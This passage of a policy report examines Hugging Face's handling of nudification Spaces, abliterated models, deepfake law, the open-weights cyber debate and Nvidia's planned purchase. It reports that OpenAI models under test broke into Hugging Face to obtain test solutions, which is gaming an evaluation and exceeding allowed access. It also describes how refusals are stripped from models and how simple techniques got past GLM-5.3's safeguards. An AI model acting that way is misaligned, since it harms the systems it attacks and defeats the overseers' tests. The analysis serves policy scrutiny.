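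Judging by the seven out of nine, a test like this would also flag many ordinary image editors, and removing them all would be drastic. Hugging Face could instead require their developers to add a check on the output. Most of the few Spaces with such a check use a free component, made for Stable Diffusion, that blocks explicit images before the user sees them.

Hugging Face hasn't changed its written rules in response. The policy was still dated 10 April 2025 when ConductAtlas captured it in August 2026, and ConductAtlas had recorded no new version by 21 October.

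### What the law requires of a host

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual deepfakes, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The 48 hours start when the person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a valid request. The Act applies to sites that mainly host users' content, which probably includes the Hub. It covers published images but not the models that make them, so a woman who finds a fake nude of herself among a LoRA's sample pictures can have the picture removed, but the LoRA can stay. An image made in a Space usually goes only to the user who asked for it, so the Hub has nothing to take down.

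Transformer reported in June 2026 that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had an explicit ban in force on distributing such tools, though Britain had passed one.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (Euronews, *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026) and carries fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin's summary of the text suggests that the ban covers both AI systems designed to make intimate images without consent and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. A general image editor with no output check could therefore break the law.

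It is less clear who would be responsible. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban is aimed at the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them. On the Hub, the developer is often a hobbyist who built a Space from someone else's model. A regulator could argue that Hugging Face also supplies the system, because it runs many Spaces on its own machines, but the company could reply that it only rents out the computers. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) makes a related objection, that a ban on apps may miss tools upstream of them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models and give hosts duties of their own. They also point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images and reserves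 its strictest platform duties for the largest sites.

Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users through their platforms. Hugging Face isn't on that list, but Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the AI Forensics findings to the Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator in July.

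### Abliterated models

An abliterated model is an open-weight model that someone altered after release so that it rarely refuses requests. None of the rules described above mentions refusals, so a model doesn't break them just by answering questions its original maker trained it to decline.

The most relevant rule prohibits content that attempts to "generate malicious code". Read broadly, it would cover almost any capable language model without safeguards, including many ordinary models that were never trained to refuse, since nearly all of them can write malware if asked. A narrower reading would cover only models that their uploaders offer for writing malware. Under that reading, Hugging Face could remove a model marketed for cyberattacks and keep a general-purpose abliterated one, even if both were equally good at writing malware.

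There is a reasonable case for this distinction, because people also use unrestricted models for fiction, security research and questions that the original model refuses out of excessive caution. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, openly states a similar test in *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. It judges a project in context, including its configuration, its documentation and how its makers market it. Hugging Face comes close to this in its 2023 newsletter, which promises to consider a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

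However, an uploader can easily evade a test based on marketing by deleting the sales pitch and leaving the weights unchanged, much as the Civitai archivists hid celebrity models behind generic names. The written policy also gives no reason why Hugging Face would remove one model advertised for cyberattacks and leave up another with the same advertisement. In the deepfake cases, Hugging Face mostly acted after journalists sent it links, and even then it removed only some of the files.

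## What does the Hub's record add to the argument over open weights?

Most arguments about open weights concern whether the laboratory that trains a model should publish it. The Hub raises the further question of whether the site offering the files makes much difference, since anyone with a copy of a public model can remove its refusals or pass it on.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that openness makes AI safer. After an intrusion into the company's systems in July 2026, he said in a statement published by OpenAI (2026) that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

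Three days later Hugging Face signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that makes the case at greater length. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Outside researchers can examine open models for weaknesses, while closed ones can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves a critical technology in the hands of a few companies.

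The Hub's record supports some of these claims better than others. Wider access is hardly in doubt, since Huang counts more than 200,000 companies among the Hub's users. The record also supports the claim about outside scrutiny. Düzgün could check GGUF files across the whole site, and Ali and Case could run 105,000 uploads, only because the files were public. But those studies looked for malware, and it is much harder to find out how a model will behave. The makers of widely used models also disclose their training data less often than they used to. The Hub's record gives the least support to the claim about power, because people who no longer depend on a single model supplier still mostly get their files from the Hub.

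The signatories feared new restrictions from the US government. The letter came out on 24 July, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that week that the government would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions if they were. The signatories don't mention China in the letter, but they defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and ask the government to address unlawful copying with targeted rules. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a ban on safety grounds. Either kind of ban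 would seriously affect the Hub, because its most downloaded family of models, Qwen, is Chinese.

Tom's Hardware noted that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By August there were 235 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access. Anthropic did not sign. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Anthropic said it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, which leaves unresolved what should happen to models that have them.

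### The case against

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts many of the benefits of open weights, and some of its own safety research needs access to them. But a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model, all of which the developer of a closed model can do. AISI concludes that for a model with dangerous abilities, this creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

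The letter's signatories concede most of the facts here, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree about whether the benefits justify releasing weights anyway, and the answer depends a lot on how capable the models are.

In AISI's tests of hacking skills, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier, in February 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and gives a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and by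 any of these measures they have well under a year.

These scores don't show that GLM-5.2 can break into a well-defended company. The model typically stalled after step 11 of AISI's main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network also had no defenders.

GLM-5.3 is more worrying. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar abilities. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

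*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives more of Anthropic's results. In one test, the models tried to build a working exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could be chance. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none.

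The 12% figure covers known flaws, which an up-to-date browser should no longer have, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the successes are likely to cluster on the easier flaws. Anthropic also had a researcher run GLM-5.3 against a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. That result is stronger evidence of danger than the 12% figure, though it comes from a single session run by an expert.

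Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models. But CAISI and Barry also rank GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so there is little reason to doubt that the model is unusually good at it.

Security companies make a similar complaint about cost and access. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that researchers worried GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) quotes George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent". CrowdStrike had nevertheless signed the letter in favour of open weights, so a company alarmed by these models may still not want to ban them.

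*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system between a ban and unrestricted release, in which a developer may release a model more openly if it has shown that doing so is safe. Z.ai took a small step in this direction by withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Some officials seem to think it is too late for any restrictions. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers from a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that they no longer believe anyone can keep AI's cybersecurity abilities from malicious users.

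### Does hosting add to the risk?

In July 2026 the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but objects that the Hub offers everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that an altered model is only "an answering machine" and that its users needn't have bad intentions.

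Weidmann is right about many users, but that doesn't settle whether hosting adds risk. The cost of altering a model is more informative. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. A criminal gang can easily afford this, so the Hub saves it very little. But once one person has paid and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it for free, including people who wouldn't have known how to make it.

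Those people still have to run the model. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that an attacker also needs enough computing power and software that lets the model use tools. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, far more than a normal laptop can hold in memory. Attackers can rent larger machines, but those who can set up the model on one are more likely to be able to get an altered model without the Hub. For now, ready-made copies probably matter more for small models, which are easier to run but worse at hacking.

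Deleting altered copies of GLM-5.3 while leaving the original online would also achieve little, because simple techniques often got past the original's safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests once its safeguards were removed, so the altered copies do save attackers some trouble. But most of the danger comes from the original weights, and Hugging Face would have to remove those too to make a real difference. Even then, people could get them from other sites.

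The Hub's record on sexual deepfakes provides better evidence that easy access matters. The people who sent AI Forensics' Spaces hundreds of sexual requests in a week needed only a browser, and many presumably couldn't have set up an image generator at home. Two months after Civitai deleted its models of real people, only about a tenth as many were on the Hub, despite users' efforts to save them. The deletion seems to have made most of these models harder to find, though some may have ended up elsewhere and users may have chosen to save the most popular ones.

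So the claim that hosting only saves effort is reasonable for skilled attackers but wrong for casual users. Casual users are most of the problem with fake nudes. How much they matter for cyberattacks depends on what an unskilled person can do with a capable model, and Anthropic's tests don't measure this, because its own researchers ran them.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert had found little public evidence of serious attacks using the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, nobody monitors a model that runs on a private machine, and a victim often can't tell which model an attacker used.

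### The July 2026 intrusion

AI models attacked Hugging Face itself in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have the test solutions and broke in to get them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then spread to several internal systems over a weekend. They accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces.

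Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened. It first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

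The episode shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can do the job instead. It doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face has a stake in this account, since it distributes GLM-5.2 and signed the open-weights letter eight days after publishing the account. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact, but it doesn't confirm that hosted models had refused.

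Hugging Face wrote that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Another remedy is for providers to approve defenders in advance, as OpenAI has since done by adding Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users. If that had happened before July, Hugging Face might have been able to use a hosted model for the work, although it would have had to send the log outside its own systems.

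The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. This case only partly supports that argument, because GLM-5.2 was almost certainly weaker than the models that broke in. It was good enough to read logs, but finding flaws before an attacker does may take a stronger model.

The attack used no open-weight models, so it provides little evidence about the danger of releasing weights today. It does support the signatories' point that closed models aren't automatically safe. But the models in the attack refused less than usual, much as an abliterated model does. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones, the public will soon be able to download a model with similar abilities.

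### Dependence on one channel

The intrusion also showed that the signatories' warning about single points of failure applies to the Hub as well as to closed models, because a successful intruder could tamper with models from many developers at once.

The Hub may soon belong to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face had earlier refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia, but Huang writes that Delangue approached Nvidia about the sale.

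Huang promises that Hugging Face will remain open to the whole industry and keep supporting open models from every developer. He says users will be free to choose their own software, cloud provider and chips, and won't need Nvidia hardware to build on the Hub or deploy models through it.

Nvidia would have reasons to favour itself. It competes with other chipmakers whose customers use the Hub, and it publishes more than 500 of its own models there. Without banning anyone, it could give its own models more prominence or be slower to fix problems on other companies' chips, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that this was deliberate. Nvidia would presumably also gain access to the Hub's internal download logs, and could use them to see which rival models are catching on long before the public knows. Huang's pledges don't mention this data.

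The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters got this from two unnamed people on 28 October. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department declined to comment. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

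Huang's announcement gives outsiders no means of enforcing the pledges. The Justice Department could make them enforceable in court by including them as conditions of a settlement. Otherwise the Hub's users would mostly have to rely on Nvidia's word. In 2025 Nvidia also promised to keep access open when it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. The department is now reviewing that purchase as well, according to 华尔街见闻, though a review isn't evidence that Nvidia broke its promise.

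Users could also leave for a mirror, but a mirror of the files wouldn't automatically have the Hub's access lists, discussions and scan results.
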